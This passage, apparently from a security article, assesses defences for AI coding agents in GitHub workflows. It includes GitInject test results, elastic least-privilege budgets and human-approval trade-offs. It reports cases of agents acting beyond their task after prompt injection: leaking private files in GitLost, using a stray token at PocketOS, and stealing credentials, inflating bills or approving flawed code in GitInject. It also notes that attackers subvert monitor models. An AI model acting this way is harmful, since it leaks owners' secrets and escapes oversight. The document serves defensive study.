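In GitLost, for example, the agent read a private file and posted it in a comment, and both requests went to GitHub. A broker that checked only the destination would have added a valid credential to each. To stop the leak, the broker would have had to check which repository the request concerned and whether the agent should read it for this task. Kenney and colleagues recommend making such checks with fixed rules outside the model. Someone has to write those rules for each service and update them when the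 service or the task changes.

A broker also protects only the credentials that people store in it. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, and a broker would not have helped unless the company had found and removed that copy.

### Agents that propose and jobs that act

The rules become simpler if the agent can't write anything itself, as in the three-job arrangement of Agentic Workflows described earlier. GitHub explains that maintainers declare which outputs they will accept, and a job with fixed commands carries them out.

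Suppose maintainers allow a triage agent to propose one comment and two labels for the issue that started the job. If an attacker persuades the agent to propose deleting a branch, nothing happens, because the fixed job has no command for deleting branches. In the earlier notation, the write token now permits only the operations in both P and C, as with a script.

This reduces flexibility somewhat. Maintainers have to predict which outputs the task will need, and the agent can't try an action, look at the result and correct it within the same run. The lost flexibility matters little for labelling issues but more for an agent that has to repair a failing release.

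The fixed job can still post harmful text, as it did in GitLost. GitHub has another model check the output for threats before the job posts it, but Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which attackers subverted such monitors too.

The agent's pull requests can also start other jobs. Since June, pull requests that GitHub's workflow bot creates can run the usual tests if a person approves them, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*. This gives maintainers less reason to add a stronger token just to start the tests.

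### Network limits and delayed updates

An attacker has to get a stolen secret off the runner to use it elsewhere, and GitHub-hosted runners have traditionally been able to connect to any server. In March, GitHub announced a firewall that would let organisations choose which destinations a job may contact and which kinds of request it may send. The firewall runs outside the runner's virtual machine, so an attacker who takes full control of the runner can't turn it off.

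GitHub planned a public preview of the firewall within six to nine months, or between late September and late December. Its summary of changes up to July lists the firewall as a technical preview that only records connections, with blocking to come later. The record can help a team find a theft and learn which destinations its jobs need to reach, but it doesn't stop the secret from leaving.

Even a firewall that blocks connections has to let most jobs reach GitHub, where the Nx and Shai-Hulud 2.0 malware uploaded victims' secrets. Blocking all requests that write to GitHub would stop these uploads, but it would also break any job that needs to post a comment or push code.

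Other changes reduce the chance that a malicious package reaches the job. Version 12 of npm's command-line program disables install scripts unless the user approves them. Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing an ordinary update. The malicious Nx and Cline releases were available for hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. But the delay applies only to Dependabot's own pull requests, so an agent that installs the newest version of a package from the command line doesn't have to wait.

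InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that many of GitHub's recent changes alter defaults rather than add options. This should make them more effective, since maintainers who never review their settings still get the protection. However, Houwing notes that existing organisations have to turn on many of the new protections themselves.

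### GitInject's defence results

Isbarov and colleagues measured what several restrictions prevent and what they cost in usefulness. They used nine of their pull request attacks and five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing missing tests. They ran each one five times under every configuration:

| Configuration | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 |
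|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout step doesn't store the job's token | 6 | 5 |
| Agent has restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Job removes Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Token not stored, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures together | 0 | 3 |
| Agent can give advice but can't merge | 9 | 4 |

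Configuring the checkout step not to store the token takes one line in the workflow file and had no drawbacks in the test. Three attempted thefts failed because the file they targeted no longer contained the token. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the change for every repository, whether or not it runs an agent. The change doesn't protect the AI provider's key, which one of the remaining attacks recovered from the running program.

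Restricting the agent's tools also stopped that theft, but the agent could no longer complete a task that needed the command line. It still approved flawed code in four attacks. Removing tools has no effect on this kind of attack because an agent can overlook a flaw without using them.

Removing Markdown files gets rid of instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` that an outsider may have changed, but it also removes ordinary documentation that the agent may need to review. The protection is incomplete because coding agents can load instructions or tools from other file types, which the researchers did not test, and vendors keep adding more.

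Two attacks still worked with all three measures in place. One ran up the owner's AI bill, and the other used the pull request's text to make the reviewer overlook a flaw. Without any defence, the attack on the reviewer had worked only against GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, so a project with a more resistant model might face only the billing attack. Four of the five ordinary tasks succeeded under the combined measures, the same number as with restricted tools alone.

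Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. An already merged instruction file could still mislead the agent. The restriction also meant losing one task in five, and a public project would probably lose more because outsiders may write most of the pull requests that need review. A company that uses the agent only on employees' code would lose very little.

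Preventing the agent from merging changed none of the nine results, since the attacks targeted credentials, reviews and bills. The restriction does keep an agent that was misled during review from merging flawed code by itself, but this helps only if the person who merges doesn't simply trust the review.

These figures cover a small set of known attacks. Nobody rewrote the attacks to get around each defence, as a determined attacker would, so a configuration may be unsafe even if no attack in the set succeeded.

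### Permissions fitted to the task

All these configurations fix the agent's permissions before it starts. In an October 2026 paper, Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which permissions grow and shrink during the work. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra permission is a lease that expires automatically. While the agent holds it, the permission uses up a budget that refills slowly.

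Whatever the budget, one rule forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. Once the agent has had access to sensitive data, the session stays labelled as having had that access even after the permission expires, because the data may still be in the model's context.

The cost of extra permissions rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the formula is:

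**Cost per minute = (sum of the weights of the extra permissions) ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)**

In the paper's example, a read permission has a weight of 1 and a write permission has a weight of 3. An agent that has read public issues already has one of the three forbidden properties, so the rate for reading a public repository's code is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds a second property, so the rate for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 12 units a minute.

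The paper compares two ways for an agent to fix a failing build. An agent that reads the code first, requests write access only when it has a fix, and returns its permissions afterwards uses 93 units and has write access for six minutes. One that requests read and write access for 20 minutes at the start uses 240 units. A model given these figures might choose the plan that uses fewer units.

In another example, instructions in a public issue tell the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. But the rules block its requests to write to a public repository, so it can't publish the code there. They would have blocked the agent in GitLost for the same reason if the owner had labelled its permissions correctly.

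The main objection is that nobody has shown this works in practice. The examples come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues present the effect on agents' choices as an open question. The limits would hold even if the costs didn't influence the model, as long as every credential passed through the system that issues the leases. A stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass that system. The budget also limits how long an agent holds a permission, which does little to prevent a disclosure that takes seconds.

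The rules would also block some legitimate work. An agent that reads a private library to explain a bug couldn't answer the user in public without a special exception. An attacker could stop the agent's normal work by making it waste its budget.

Existing tools can provide part of the benefit. GitHub Apps can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, so a fixed job could request a suitable token before each agent starts. This may be enough for an agent that performs the same task every time, but the elastic system would be more useful for one whose tasks vary.

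### Human approval

A person can approve an agent's work before the job starts, before a particular action or before the result takes effect. GitHub has required approval for workflow runs from first-time contributors since 2021. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval stops every attack they tested, because the agent never runs. But once a maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same text with the same access it would have had without the approval step. Approval helps only if the maintainer notices the attack, which may be in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. Requiring approval also removes much of the reason for using an agent, since a person has to read each contribution first.

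Approving individual actions takes even more attention. If an agent runs 1,000 times a month and asks three questions per run, answering them at 20 seconds each would take almost 17 hours a month. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But people who expect to approve nearly everything are likely to stop reading closely.

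Approval is more practical for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or publishing a release. npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026. The pipeline uploads a new version to a waiting area, and it becomes public only after a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub says that a trusted publishing token can't give this approval, so malicious code in the release job could submit a package but not release it. A maintainer would probably have questioned Cline's unplanned release at 3:26 a.m.

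Private DevOps (2026) warns that staged publishing doesn't stop a compromised job from publishing directly unless the maintainers set the package to accept only staged releases. It also doesn't require a second person to approve a release, because any maintainer who can publish the package can approve it. A project that releases a test version every night, as Cline did, would need somebody to approve a release every day.

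The person approving also needs reliable information. If an attacker controls the agent, the agent's explanation of a request may be part of the attack. Parkinson and colleagues recommend instead showing the approver facts from the system that issues permissions, such as the original task and the repositories requested. In their example, the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a job meant to summarise issues, which is much easier to refuse than 22 separate prompts.

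### Coverage of each measure

One attack can fall under more than one column because theft and misuse in place are kinds of harm, while malicious dependencies and prompt injection are ways to cause them.

| Measure | Theft | Misuse in place | Malicious dependency | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained token | Limits what the thief can do | Limits what the job can do | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
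| Short-lived token or trusted publishing | Copies soon stop working | No help while the job runs | No help inside the release job | Helps only if the agent leaks the token |
| Credential broker | Leaves fewer credentials to copy | Helps only if it checks each action | Hides credentials from code in the agent's sandbox | Prevents some leaks, but not harmful requests |
| Agent proposes, fixed job acts | Keeps the write token from the agent | Blocks actions that maintainers didn't allow | Little help if the fixed job runs the package | Blocks other actions, but not harmful text |
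| Firewall that blocks connections | Stops transfers to unapproved servers | Little help on approved services | Stops some thefts | Little help if the agent can post publicly |
| Delayed updates and disabled install scripts | Fewer thefts by new packages | Fewer harmful actions by new packages | Helps unless the job bypasses them | No direct help |
| Restricted tools | Stopped the tested command-line thefts | Blocks actions that need the missing tools | Little help once the code runs | Doesn't protect the agent's judgment |
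| Trusted authors only | Blocks outsiders' attempts through the agent | Blocks outsiders' attempts through the agent | No help | Doesn't cover files already merged |
| Elastic privilege (not yet tested in practice) | Leases limit how long copies work | Refuses forbidden combinations | No help with credentials outside the system | Limits what a misled agent can combine |
| Human approval | Helps if the job can't start without it | Helps with rare, serious actions | Can stop a malicious release, but not a theft during the build | Helps if the person notices the attack |
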